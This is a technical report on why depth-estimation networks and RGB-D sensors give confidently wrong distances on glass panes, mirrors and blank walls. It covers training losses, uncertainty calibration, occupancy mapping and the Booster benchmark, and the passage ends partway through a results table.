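# Confidently wrong depth estimates on glass, mirrors and textureless surfaces

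## How robots measure depth, and the surfaces that mislead them

Depth estimation means finding the distance from a camera to the surface seen at each pixel of its image. The result is a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. Robots use depth maps to steer around obstacles and plan arm movements, and neural networks now produce many of these maps from ordinary camera images. The leading two-camera networks have an error rate close to 1% on popular benchmarks (Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues, 2023, *Booster*), but they struggle with glass and mirrors.

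A wheeled robot stands two metres from a closed glass door. Behind the door is a furnished meeting room, whose back wall is six metres from the robot. The robot's camera shows the furniture almost as if the door were open because the glass has hardly any texture of its own, as the Spanish technology site Xataka observes of a similar room. To help the robot avoid the door, a depth map must record two metres at every pixel the pane covers. If it records six metres there, it gives the correct distance to the back wall but doesn't help the robot avoid the glass.

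Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, call the surface that matters here the first physical surface, meaning the nearest surface along a camera ray that would stop a solid object. A corridor can produce the same image whether the camera faces it through an open doorway, in a mirror, on a screen or through a window. With the open doorway, the first physical surface is the corridor itself. In the other cases, it is the mirror glass, the display panel or the window pane. An ordinary depth map stores only one distance per pixel, so somebody has to choose which surface to record. For their benchmark, Zama Ramirez and colleagues label only the closest one, reasoning that driving, obstacle avoidance and robotic manipulation all depend on it.

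### Four ways of estimating depth

A monocular depth network estimates depth from a single image, which is not enough to determine distance, since a small chair nearby and a large chair further away can cover exactly the same pixels. Qian, Trescakova and colleagues (2023), in *The Second Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. The network therefore also relies on regularities in its training images, such as the usual size of objects and layout of rooms. Many monocular networks output only a relative depth p, which must be multiplied by a scale s and added to a shift t to give a distance in metres. These networks don't provide s or t, so Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, fit them to the readings of a depth sensor. Other networks output metres directly, but Zheng and colleagues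 find that these often get the scale wrong on glass.

A stereo network compares the images of two cameras a known distance apart, the baseline. Suppose the cameras point the same way, with focal length f (in pixels) and baseline B. A point at depth Z and sideways position X appears at column fX/Z in the left image and at column f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two columns is the disparity d = fB/Z, and solving for depth gives

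depth = focal length × baseline / disparity.

With a focal length of 800 pixels and a baseline of 6.3 cm, the glass door at two metres has a disparity of about 25 pixels, and the back wall at six metres has a disparity of about 8. By the same formula, depth errors grow with distance, so a one-pixel error in disparity shifts the estimate by about 8 cm for the door and about 70 cm for the wall.

Finding the disparity is harder than the arithmetic. It requires deciding which pixel in the right image shows the same point as a given pixel in the left. RAFT-Stereo, the network that Zama Ramirez and colleagues used to make their labels, computes a description of each pixel and scores its similarity to every pixel in the same row of the other image. It then refines a disparity map by repeatedly looking up these scores. The method works if a point looks similar from both cameras and nothing else in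 the row looks like it.

Self-supervised depth networks use the same geometry, but only during training. The network estimates depth for one image, and a program uses that depth to rebuild the image from pixels of a second view. With a stereo pair, the program fills position (x, y) of the left image with the colour at (x − d, y) in the right image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the photometric loss, which is the difference in appearance between the rebuilt image and the real one. This method requires no measured distances. Qian and colleagues trace it to work on stereo pairs by Garg and colleagues, and to SfM-Learner, which needs only video from one moving camera because a second network estimates the camera's motion. Once trained, the depth network commonly runs on one image at a time, like other monocular networks.

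RGB-D cameras return a colour image and a depth map, which they measure using light they emit. *Modelling depth for nonparametric foreground segmentation using RGBD devices* (2016) describes one design, in which an emitter casts an infrared pattern on the scene and a camera compares the pattern's appearance with a stored reference. Intel's RealSense D435, a common camera on research robots, combines a pattern with stereo. It projects infrared light and matches two views of it, according to *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026). Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to reach a surface and return. The distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light.

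### What light does at glass, at a mirror and at a blank wall

A matt surface scatters light in all directions, so a point on it looks much the same from every position. An ideal surface of this kind is called Lambertian, and most depth methods rely on surfaces being close to Lambertian. A clear pane is far from Lambertian. It lets most of the light from the meeting room straight through and reflects only a little of the light on the robot's side. Karim and colleagues set this reflection at 5.4 to 13.8% for a head-on view in their simulations. The reflected share rises steeply at grazing angles, so a shop window seen from far along the pavement can look like a mirror.

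Moving the robot slightly to one side may not reveal whether it is facing a glass pane or an open doorway. In the basic optical model of Karim and colleagues, which leaves out reflection, the views through both shift identically when the camera moves. The robot can then tell them apart only with another clue, such as the faint reflection or, in a real building, a door frame or handle.

A mirror reflects nearly all light at the angle at which it arrived, so a reflected object appears as far behind the glass as it really is in front. If a chair is one metre in front of a mirror and the robot is two metres from the mirror, the chair's reflection has the disparity of a chair three metres away. Two cameras can match that reflection perfectly well. Zama Ramirez and colleagues suspect that finding a mirror's depth by matching pixels may have no proper solution. They are more hopeful about monocular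 networks, which can in principle infer a mirror's position from the furniture and wall around it. In their example, the monocular network does better on the mirror than the stereo network but still makes large errors.

A uniform wall is difficult for a different reason. Light behaves as the methods expect, but the wall has no texture, so a wrong disparity can lead to a pixel of the same colour as the right one. Karim and colleagues note that in their own image test, two different geometries may look the same on a featureless patch. A projected pattern largely solves this problem by adding temporary texture to the wall, but it passes through a clear pane. To label transparent objects, Zama Ramirez and colleagues first covered them with paint or spray, then projected random patterns onto them.

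| Kind of estimate | What it relies on | Clear glass | Mirror | Uniform wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monocular network | Room layout and object sizes indicate the nearest surface | The layout may suit an open doorway equally well | The reflection resembles a further room | Few clues remain if the wall fills the image |
| Stereo network | The true match lies on the nearest surface, and no other match fits | The matches lie on the room behind | The matches lie on the reflected room | Many matches fit |
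| Self-supervised network (in training) | The correct depth gives the best reconstruction | The depth of the room behind reconstructs the view better | The depth of the reflection reconstructs the view better | Many depths reconstruct the view equally well |
| RGB-D camera | Its light returns directly from the nearest surface | The light passes through or glances off | The light takes a detour by way of the mirror or never returns | Usually holds |

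### Holes and false readings

RGB-D cameras go wrong on transparent objects in two ways, by returning no depth or by returning the depth of whatever lies behind the object. *ClearGrasp* (2019), a method for finding the shape of transparent objects so that a robot can handle them, calls the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error. *Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (2023), a review, reverses the labels. To avoid confusion, this report uses "hole" for a missing reading and "false reading" for a believable but wrong distance.

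Holes typically come from highlights, where a bright reflection alters the infrared pattern, the matching fails and the camera returns no distance. False readings come from light that goes through the object, strikes the background and returns. *RFTrans* (2023) explains that light from a background point bends as it passes through a refracting object, and the camera assigns that point's depth to a pixel that shows the object's surface. One pane of glass can cause both errors. Xataka describes how part of a laser's signal can pass through glass and bounce off the objects behind it, while another part glances away and never reaches the receiver.

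Software can detect a hole with a single comparison, because the pixel contains zero or no value, but a false reading has no such marker. Tsai's navigation software, for example, accepts any distance between 0.17 and 10 metres, so it would accept a reading of six metres from the back wall behind the pane. Comparing neighbouring pixels would not help much either, because the wall is smooth and its edges are where one would expect them. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a study of mirrors, observes that a depth map can look plausible in each small region and still fail to represent the physical surfaces.

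Careless repair can turn a hole in the depth map into a false reading. *Diffusion-Based Depth Inpainting for Transparent and Reflective Objects* (2024) warns that models which are good at filling ordinary gaps, such as those behind an occluding object, tend to give a transparent object the depth of the background and a reflective object the depth of whatever it reflects. *MIR-Depth* (2026) concludes that repair must both fill holes and correct wrong measurements. Correction is much harder. The method of Zheng and colleagues can handle large panes as long as the sensor returns mostly missing values there, but when wrong distances cover most of the image, it fits to those distances and the corrected map is wrong as well.

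The neural networks described above normally return a distance for every pixel, so their mistakes on glass, mirrors and walls are wrong distances rather than missing ones.

### Uncertainty, ranking and calibration

A second number might indicate an error that the distance itself does not reveal. Uncertainty is meant to indicate how large the depth error may be at each pixel, while confidence rises as the expected error falls. Either can support abstention, in which the system reports no depth because the evidence is insufficient to determine it.

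Tsai's software contains a worked example of confidence. A small network assigns each RGB-D reading a reliability R between 0 and 1, and it learns from targets of the form

R = exp(−|measured depth − reference depth| / σ).

Here σ is the camera's ordinary noise, about 2 cm at two metres and 15 cm at six metres by Tsai's formula. A reading that agrees with the reference scores 1, and one that is off by σ scores about 0.37. The reference is the median of up to five successive depth maps from the same camera, aligned by a program. Comparing readings with this median exposes those that flicker from frame to frame, as readings from glare on a polished floor often do. But if every frame records the back wall where the door should be, the reference is the back wall too, and the false reading gets a target close to 1.

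Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a blurred or dark patch of the image, and networks usually predict it through an extra output. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data included too few similar scenes. Researchers typically estimate it by running several models, or one model several times with random changes, and measuring how much the predicted depths differ.

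The usefulness of these uncertainty estimates depends on their ranking and calibration. Ranking is how well the uncertainty orders pixels from small to large error, so that a robot can discard the worst ones. Calibration is how well the size of the uncertainty matches the size of the errors, which a robot needs in order to choose a safety margin. A network can have one without the other. For example, if it reports an uncertainty of 1 cm for errors of 10 cm and 2 cm for errors of 20 cm, its ranking is perfect but its uncertainties are ten times too small. The dangerous case on the glass door is an error of four metres with an uncertainty of a few centimetres, which ordinary training can produce.

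### From depth map to free space

A robot seldom steers by the depth map directly. Its software first converts the distances into a map of the space around it. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), an open-source mapping library, divides that space into small cubes. It marks the cube at the end of each measured ray as occupied and the cubes between the sensor and that end point as free. Cubes the sensor has not measured remain unknown. The robot can plan only through cubes that measurements have shown to be free. The scheme suits both robot arms and vehicles.

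A false reading of six metres at the door places an obstacle at the back wall and marks the whole line up to the wall as free, including the two-metre point where the pane stands. The reading therefore counts as positive evidence that the door is not there.

Further frames add to that evidence. OctoMap stores for each cube the log-odds L = log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the cube is occupied, and adds a term for each new measurement:

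L(new) = L(old) + L(measurement).

If free and occupied measurements carry equal weight, a cube measured as free k times needs about k occupied measurements before it counts as occupied. Hornung and colleagues cap L so that the map can adapt to changes more quickly. The sum works well for random noise, which cancels out over many frames. An error that recurs in every frame accumulates, so the map assigns a higher probability to the pane being open space as the robot approaches.

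Robots that drive on a floor often use a flat grid instead. ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d*, which documents a mapping package for the Robot Operating System, calls the two steps marking and clearing. Marking enters an obstacle in a cell, and clearing traces a ray outwards from the sensor. Cells can be free, occupied or unknown, and according to the documentation, users can decide what unknown should mean. One of the package's map types tracks unknown space only if the user turns that on. Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, which documents a newer navigation system, also describes ray tracing for laser scanners and depth sensors.

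These settings determine how the robot handles a hole in the depth data. Tsai treats unknown cells as impassable, and rejected readings neither mark cells as occupied nor clear them. The robot therefore won't plan a path through a pane that the camera fails to measure, unless earlier readings have already cleared it. Under a looser configuration, the robot could drive into the pane. Treating unknown cells as impassable makes no difference when the software accepts a false reading, because the cells in front of the back wall are then no longer unknown.

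## Why training can yield a wrong surface with low uncertainty

Training adjusts a depth network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the training data. On a glass pane, the distance to the room behind often fits the data better than the distance to the glass. If the network also predicts an uncertainty, the same data determine how small that uncertainty becomes. We can derive both effects with some arithmetic on a single pane.

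### Matching the wall or the reflection

If two cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m, a surface at a depth of Z metres has a disparity of 700 × 0.12/Z = 84/Z pixels. A clear pane 1.5 m from the cameras then has a disparity of 84/1.5 = 56 pixels, and a wall with patterned paper behind it, 4 m from the cameras, has a disparity of 84/4 = 21 pixels.

Suppose a flower on the wallpaper appears at column 400 of the left image and column 379 of the right image, 21 columns away. To output the depth of the pane, a stereo network would have to pair the flower with column 344, where the right image shows a different piece of wallpaper about 20 cm along the wall. Column 379 is the better match, so the network correctly pairs the flower with it and outputs 4 m, the depth of the wall behind the pane.

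If a mirror replaces the pane and a lamp stands 2 m in front of it, half a metre behind the cameras and off to one side, the lamp's reflection appears 2 m behind the mirror. The reflection is therefore 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 m from the cameras and has a disparity of 24 pixels, while the mirror's surface still has a disparity of 56 pixels. The reflection matches exactly between the two images, so the resulting depth is 2 m too large.

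A real pane combines both cases. If it transmits 92% of the light from the wall and reflects 8% of the light from the lamp, each camera records a strong picture of the wallpaper and a faint picture of the lamp. The wallpaper shifts by 21 pixels between the cameras and the lamp by 24. Only things on the glass or at the same depth, such as dust, a sticker or the door frame, shift by 56 pixels. To output the glass's depth of 1.5 m, the network has to rely on those clues or on what it has learned about the layout of rooms.

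### The photometric loss at a pane

Self-supervised networks inherit this problem through their loss. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, compare the rebuilt image with the real one using

error = 0.425 × (1 − SSIM) + 0.15 × |difference in pixel values|.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. With a disparity of 21 pixels, the program rebuilds the pane region of the left image from the correct pieces of wallpaper, so SSIM is 1 and both the difference in pixel values and the error are 0. With a disparity of 56 pixels, it fills each pixel with wallpaper from 20 cm further along, and the error is positive unless the pattern repeats. The loss is therefore lower for the wrong surface than for the correct one.

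The faint reflection of the lamp changes this very little. Suppose unrelated points in the scene differ by 50 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At the wall's disparity, the mismatched reflection contributes about 8% of that, or 4 grey levels. At the pane's disparity, the mismatched wallpaper alone contributes 46.

Additional views don't help either. Monodepth2, the network of Godard and colleagues, can train on neighbouring video frames as well as stereo pairs, and its loss uses only the smallest error among the available views at each pixel. This rule deals with points that are hidden in one view but visible in another. With a clear pane, however, all the views are consistent with the depth of the wall behind it. Godard and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a huge number of incorrect depths can reconstruct another view correctly, even when the camera positions are known.

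Glossy surfaces cause a slightly different error. A highlight on a polished floor changes in brightness and position as the camera moves, so there may be no depth at which the two images agree. *3D Distillation* (Shi, Dikov and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor performance of self-supervised networks on reflective surfaces to this, since the photometric loss assumes that a point looks the same from every view. A clean, flat mirror can satisfy this assumption, but at the depth of the reflected object instead of the mirror's surface.

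Some newer training methods change the loss. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Robust to Reflective Surface Leveraged by Triplet Mining* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that penalises the network for inappropriately reducing the photometric error in reflective regions. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition for Robust Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Reflective Surfaces* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) identifies reflective areas and excludes their corrupted training signal. Both papers report better depth on reflective surfaces, which supports the view that the loss is a source of the error. Both methods depend on finding the reflective regions first.

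### Many depths for a uniform wall

On a uniform wall, the photometric loss is the same for the right depth and many wrong ones. Suppose every pixel of a white wall has the value 200, and the wall covers columns 100 to 600 of the right image. For a pixel at column 400 of the left image, any disparity from 0 to 300 gives a match with the value 200. The loss is therefore zero for every depth from 28 cm to infinity.

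A second term then becomes important. Godard and colleagues add a smoothness loss, which along each row of the image is

smoothness loss = |change in d*| × exp(−|change in pixel value|),

where d* is the disparity divided by the average disparity of the image. They apply the same formula down each column. The exponential allows disparity to change more cheaply at visible edges, where one object often ends and another begins. The whole term has a weight of only 0.001, but that is enough to matter where the photometric loss is zero.

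The smoothness loss can spread a correct depth inwards from a skirting board or a picture frame, where the two views can be matched, but different surfaces can have almost the same loss. Suppose the wall recedes, so that its disparity falls from 30 pixels at one end to 20 at the other. A steady slope and a sudden step in the middle of the wall have practically the same smoothness loss, because both change the disparity by 10 pixels in total. If the wall fills the whole image, any constant disparity gives a smoothness loss of zero because d* equals 1 everywhere, so the network's output depends on what it has learned from other scenes.

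Monodepth2 may not use the wall's pixels for photometric training. Its loss includes a pixel only if the rebuilt image matches the target frame better there than the unwarped neighboring frame does. This rule is meant to exclude frames in which the camera stands still and objects that move along with it. On a perfectly uniform wall, both errors are zero, so the pixel drops out. Godard and colleagues list low texture among the reasons a pixel may look unchanged between frames.

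The Monodepth2 paper also reports that earlier methods made the problem worse by computing part of the loss on shrunken images, where faint texture disappears. Large untextured regions of the intermediate depth maps then received wrong depths. Monodepth2 enlarges these depth maps to full size before rebuilding the image, which can help on a wall with slight marks or grain, but not on one with no texture at all.

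### Labels that record the background

Supervised networks learn from labels, which are usually distances measured by a sensor. Suppose a glass pane is 1.5 m away and the wall behind it is 4 m away. If the sensor measures the wall instead of the pane, the pane is labeled 4 m. An output of 1.5 m then counts as an error of 2.5 m, and an output of 4 m counts as correct. Many scenes with such labels train the network to predict the distance to the surface behind the glass.

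A hole in the sensor's depth map has a milder effect. The loss normally skips pixels without a label, so the network learns neither a wrong depth nor the right one from them. It still learns from furniture and walls in open rooms, and it can apply that knowledge to the same furniture behind glass. Such holes are common. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* (2026) reports noisy and missing labels at reflective surfaces in NYUv2, a widely used set of indoor images with depth from Microsoft's Kinect camera. Zama Ramirez and colleagues attribute the large errors of monocular networks on mirrors and similar objects to the lack of accurate labels in most real training data.

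*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) traces such label errors to the methods used to collect depth data. Depth sensors measure transparent objects inaccurately, stereo matching produces poor labels on untextured or repetitive surfaces, and reconstructing a scene from many photographs works poorly when objects move. The researchers found that networks trained on these labels make similar mistakes, so they replaced all the labelled real images in their training data with synthetic ones. A graphics program can provide the depth of a glass vase without measuring it, because it already has the position of every surface in the scene.

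Zama Ramirez and colleagues had judged synthetic images too unrealistic for this purpose, saying that monocular networks trained on them did not generalise well to the real world. Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem. They tried four families of pretrained image encoders, and only DINOv2-G, the largest model of one family, gave satisfactory results after training on synthetic images alone. It still made mistakes on skies and people, which the synthetic scenes rarely contained.

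To address this, Depth Anything V2 trains a large "teacher" network on 595,000 synthetic images, uses it to estimate depth for 62 million real images, and then trains smaller "student" networks on those estimates. On a test of transparent surfaces, it scored 83.6%, compared with 53.5% for the first version and 25.9% for MiDaS, an older network. The improvement is consistent with bad labels having caused many of the errors. However, the second version also has a larger teacher and a different training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

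A student network trained on a teacher network's depth estimates can learn the teacher's errors. If the teacher places a pane at 4 m, the student's label is 4 m. Yang and colleagues leave out the 10% of each image where the student's estimates differ most from the teacher's, because the teacher may be wrong there. This can remove erratic mistakes, but if the student has learned to place panes at the distance of the wall behind them, as the teacher does, their estimates match and the filter keeps those pixels.

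*Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* applies a similar procedure to NYUv2. Its training labels come from Depth Anything V2, adjusted linearly so that their 10th and 90th percentiles match those of the Kinect's distances. The new labels cover every pixel and have no visible artefacts, but on glass they include any errors Depth Anything V2 makes there. *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025) describes a later network trained instead on synthetic scenes with exact depth, because real datasets often have blurred edges and missing values.

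### How the loss determines the uncertainty

The usual way to train an uncertainty output appears in Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* For each pixel, the network predicts a depth ŷ and a standard deviation σ. With y as the label, the loss is

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. It is small when the label is probable under a bell curve with centre ŷ and width σ. A large σ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the network can't lower its loss just by predicting high uncertainty everywhere. Training the uncertainty output requires only depth labels.

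To find the best σ, take a group of training pixels that look alike, so that the network gives them all the same ŷ and σ. Let m be their mean squared error. The average loss is then m/(2σ²) + ½ log σ². Setting its derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

−m / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²) = 0, and therefore σ² = m.

The best ŷ is the average of the labels, since that minimises m. The best σ is their standard deviation. The calculation doesn't use the true distance to the pane.

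Suppose every label on panes like the one in the example gives the depth of the wall behind the pane, 4 m, with a scatter of 5 cm. The network learns to output 4 m ± 0.05 m. The pane is 2.5 m nearer, or 50 standard deviations from the predicted depth. A single correct label would produce a loss of about 1,250 from the first term alone, but the training data contain no such label.

The result changes if some of the labels are correct. With one label in ten at 1.5 m and the rest at 4 m, the average is

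0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.75 m,

and the standard deviation is

√(0.9 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 2.25²) = 0.75 m.

The pane stands at 1.5 m, three standard deviations below the predicted depth of 3.75 m. A robot that avoids everything within three standard deviations of the predicted depth would therefore stop in time, even though that depth is a point in the air between the pane and the wall. In general, if a share p of the labels shows the pane, the pane is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the predicted depth, apart from the small effect of the 5 cm scatter.

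| Labels that show the pane | Predicted depth | Predicted standard deviation | Distance from prediction to pane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 m | 0.05 m | 50 standard deviations |
| 1 in 100 | 3.98 m | 0.25 m | about 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.75 m | 0.75 m | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.75 m | 1.25 m | 1 |

Kendall and Gal see an advantage in dividing the squared error by σ², since this lets the network reduce the influence of erroneous labels. But the loss can't distinguish erroneous labels from correct ones. If nine in ten labels for a glass pane give the depth of the wall behind it, the correct label is the outlier, and the network may reduce its influence instead.

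### Confidence-weighted losses

Many recent networks that reconstruct a scene in 3D from several images predict a confidence C instead of a standard deviation. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, analyse the loss behind it,

loss = Σ (C e − α log C),

where e is the distance between the predicted point and its label, α is a fixed constant and the sum runs over all pixels. The first term makes errors more costly where confidence is high, and the second term favours high confidence. For a single pixel, setting the derivative e − α/C to zero gives C = α/e. For a group of pixels that look alike, the best confidence is

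C = α / (mean training error of the group).

Dividing α by C therefore gives the mean training error, which Deng and colleagues treat as the network's uncertainty. If every label on the pane is within about 5 cm of 4 m, this uncertainty is also about 5 cm.

For mixed labels, the confidence-weighted loss gives a less cautious answer than the Gaussian one. Because e isn't squared, the best prediction is close to the median of the labels rather than their average. With one label in ten on the pane, the median is still about 4 m. The mean error is about 0.3 m, so the distance from the prediction to the pane is more than eight times the uncertainty, compared with three times under the Gaussian loss. The loss Kendall and Gal use in their experiments has the same property. They replace the squared error with the absolute error because it usually works better.

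The uncertainty also has an upper limit. The networks in the family that Deng and colleagues examine compute confidence as C = 1 + exp(x), which is always greater than 1, so the uncertainty α/C is always less than α. Errors are relative to the average distance of the points in the scene. If α were 0.2 and that distance were 4 m, the uncertainty would stay below 0.8 m, however badly the network had done in training.

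Networks approach these theoretical optima in practice. Deng and colleagues continued training DUSt3R, a network in this family, on a dataset from its original training. At first, its errors were on average 2.79 times its uncertainty. After roughly 300 updates the ratio was 1.10, and over ten further passes through the data it stayed between 0.91 and 1.12. They also trained a new confidence output on top of the network. Its uncertainty was the right size on the training frames but too small on held-out frames. Insufficient training therefore doesn't explain the overconfidence they also measured in released networks on new scenes.

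Deng and colleagues found an even closer parallel to the pane in another network, StreamVGGT, which learned from the outputs of a teacher network. When they compared its predictions with the teacher's, its uncertainty roughly matched the size of its errors. When they compared them with the true geometry, the errors were 2.2 times as large as the uncertainty. The experiment wasn't about glass, but it shows that a network's uncertainty can reflect how closely it matches its training target without accounting for errors in the target itself.

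### When uncertainty does rise

The same calculation predicts high uncertainty where similar pixels have conflicting labels. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of near-identical close-up images of white walls at 1, 2 and 3 m, all correctly labelled. The Gaussian loss then leads the network to output 2 m ± 0.8 m. The depth is often wrong, but the uncertainty is large enough to warn the robot. Kendall and Gal likewise expect very high uncertainty for an image of a featureless wall.

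They also report evidence that seems to contradict the pane example. In their depth maps, the predicted aleatoric uncertainty was higher on reflective surfaces, at large distances and at the edges of objects. This observation comes from example images, not from measurements across many mirrors or panes. The loss would also produce this pattern if the sensor measured a reflective surface correctly only some of the time, because the labels would then conflict. The dangerous panes are those on which the sensor makes the same mistake every time, because the labels then agree and the network can learn the wrong depth with low uncertainty.

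A self-supervised network can assign high confidence to its depth estimate even on a blank wall. If the photometric error replaces e in the confidence-weighted loss, that error is close to zero at every depth on the wall. On a clean pane, it is close to zero at the depth of the room behind the glass. The confidence that minimises the loss, α/e, is therefore high on both surfaces. It reflects how well the colours match between the two views, but a good match on these surfaces is only weak evidence of their distance.

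### Why several networks can agree on the wrong depth

Epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among several models or runs, might still expose the error. The models usually form an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting weights. Dropout is cheaper because it uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its units on each run. Kendall and Gal run theirs 50 times per image. They then combine the two kinds of uncertainty as

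total variance = variance of the predicted depths + average of the predicted σ².

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the aleatoric term as the average spread that the ensemble members have learned.

Suppose five networks train on labels that place panes at the depth of the wall behind them. For the pane in the example, they predict 3.97, 3.99, 4.00, 4.02 and 4.02 m, each with σ = 0.05 m. The standard deviation of the five depths is about 2 cm. Combining it with σ gives a total uncertainty of just over 5 cm, although all five networks are wrong by about 2.5 m.

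The reason is that disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. Write the prediction of member k as

ŷₖ = true depth + shared error + own errorₖ.

Subtracting one ensemble member's prediction from another's cancels the true depth and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. Members trained on the same data with the same loss move towards the same optimum, so on a pane with consistently wrong labels, their individual errors can be tiny while the shared error is 2.5 m. Adding more members of the same kind gives a better estimate of the spread of individual errors, but it doesn't reveal the shared error.

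More data can even increase the agreement. Kendall and Gal trained their network on a quarter, half and all of Make3D, a set of outdoor images with laser-scanned depth. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed at about 0.5. This is desirable when the labels are good, because the network has less left to learn. If the added data are panes labelled with the wall's depth, the epistemic uncertainty should shrink in the same way, but around the wrong depth.

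Disagreement is more likely when training has not determined the answer. When Kendall and Gal took the network trained on all of Make3D and tested it on NYUv2's indoor images, its epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They also found higher variance on objects that were rare in the training set, such as people. A pane could likewise raise the variance if the training data contained few scenes like it. However, a clean pane in front of a furnished room is barely visible, so the image mostly looks like a furnished room, which may be very common in the training data.

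Ensemble members can also disagree because they learned from different labels. Suppose three networks train on sensor data and predict 4 m, while two others train on synthetic scenes with correctly labelled panes and predict 1.5 m. Their average is 3 m, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 m. The pane is little more than one standard deviation from the average, so the disagreement gives a clear warning. An ensemble that combines different kinds of sensor could produce similar disagreement, provided that they don't all measure the room behind the pane.

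If the networks instead all train on the same mixed labels, with one in ten on the pane, each member predicts about 3.75 m ± 0.75 m under the Gaussian loss. Their depths agree, so the epistemic variance is close to zero, but the average of their predicted σ² still reflects the conflict in the labels. A robot that used only the disagreement between members would miss that conflict.

Drawing several depth maps from a single network whose output varies randomly between runs has a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues did this with Marigold and found that the disagreement among ten samples understated the error on all 13 of their datasets.

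### Scenes that no single image can distinguish

Better labels and more varied ensembles can correct many of these errors, but a single image sometimes doesn't contain enough information to determine the depth. A network that takes one image computes its output from the pixels alone, so if a pane and an open doorway produce identical pixels, it must give them the same depth and the same uncertainty.

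Suppose the wall is again at 4 m and the pane, in the scene that has one, is at 1.5 m. An output of 4 m is correct for the doorway and wrong by 2.5 m for the pane, while an output of 1.5 m does the reverse. An output of 2.75 m is wrong by 1.25 m in both scenes. The two errors add up to at least 2.5 m for any output, and this limit applies to every single-image method, whatever its size, training data or loss.

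Karim and colleagues demonstrated the limit with simulated scenes. Each set contained an opening, a flat display and a mirror, arranged so that all three produced the same first view to within a trillionth of a pixel. A classifier given only this view identified the right one a third of the time, the same as guessing. Because the scenes were designed to match, the experiment doesn't show how often real panes are this hard to recognise.

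When the images are identical, uncertainty can still be useful, but only as a measure of how common each scene is. If one in ten such views contains a pane, an output of 3.75 m ± 0.75 m is calibrated on average. Reporting both distances, with probabilities of 10% and 90%, would be more informative. Both outputs are calibrated only if panes are as common in the training data as in the building where the robot works. A network trained on data with panes in 1% of such views would report a standard deviation of 0.25 m, which is much too small for an office where half of the doorways have glass doors.

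In the basic model of Karim and colleagues, moving the camera doesn't distinguish a clear pane from an opening either, because light leaves a flat pane in the same direction it entered, only slightly displaced. In a nearly head-on view, this makes the wall appear closer by t(1 − 1/n), where t is the thickness of the glass and n is its refractive index. For a 6 mm pane with n = 1.5, the wall appears 2 mm closer, and this doesn't change when the camera moves. If the camera moves 12 cm sideways, the wallpaper shifts by 21 pixels, just as it would through an open doorway with the wall 2 mm closer. The second camera of the stereo pair is also 12 cm to the side, so its image doesn't distinguish the two scenes either.

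A mirror behaves the same way. The lamp's reflection shifts by 24 pixels, exactly as a real lamp 3.5 m away behind an opening would. The two can be told apart only if there is another cue, such as the robot's own reflection. Karim and colleagues use these predictions in a method that moves the camera and abstains if no available movement can separate the remaining explanations. When they added the weak reflection of real glass to their simulations, in 22.7% of pane scenes at least one permitted movement could distinguish the pane from every alternative.

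## Benchmark errors on glass and mirrors

Measuring a network's error on glass or a mirror requires the true distance to the surface, which depth sensors often cannot provide. Zama Ramirez and colleagues point out that the usual test sets either contain no such objects or have no labels where they appear, because the sensors failed there. A network could therefore score well on those sets however badly it estimated the depth of glass. They built their own dataset, Booster, to supply the missing objects and labels.

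### True distances for glass

Booster contains 606 stereo pairs of 85 indoor scenes, taken at 12 megapixels by two cameras about 8 cm apart. The researchers first photographed each scene as it was, under several kinds of lighting. They then painted the glass and mirrors and took about a hundred more pairs while six projectors cast changing coloured patterns over the room. They used RAFT-Stereo to score the possible matches in every painted pair and averaged the scores, so a spot left plain by one pattern could gain texture from another. They sharpened the resulting disparity maps, then removed the remaining faults by hand. The networks under test receive only the unpainted photographs.

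Two checks suggest that the labels are accurate. On 153 flat regions, the labelled disparities differed from a fitted plane by 0.053 pixels on average. The researchers also compared the labels with laser scanner measurements in some sample scenes, and about 82% of the measurements agreed to within a centimetre.

The Booster dataset sorts surfaces into four classes by how closely a reflected or transmitted object resembles the real one. The table shows the errors of CREStereo, the most accurate stereo network tested, on images 4,112 pixels wide. The last column gives its error after further training on Booster's labelled scenes, supplemented with images from another dataset.

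| Surface | Pixels wrong by more than 2 pixels of disparity | Mean error (pixels) | Mean error after further training (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt | 25.6% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Glossy tiles, rough metal, frosted glass | 36.3% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Coloured or textured glass, uneven shiny surfaces | 62.8% | 20.9 | 4.8 |
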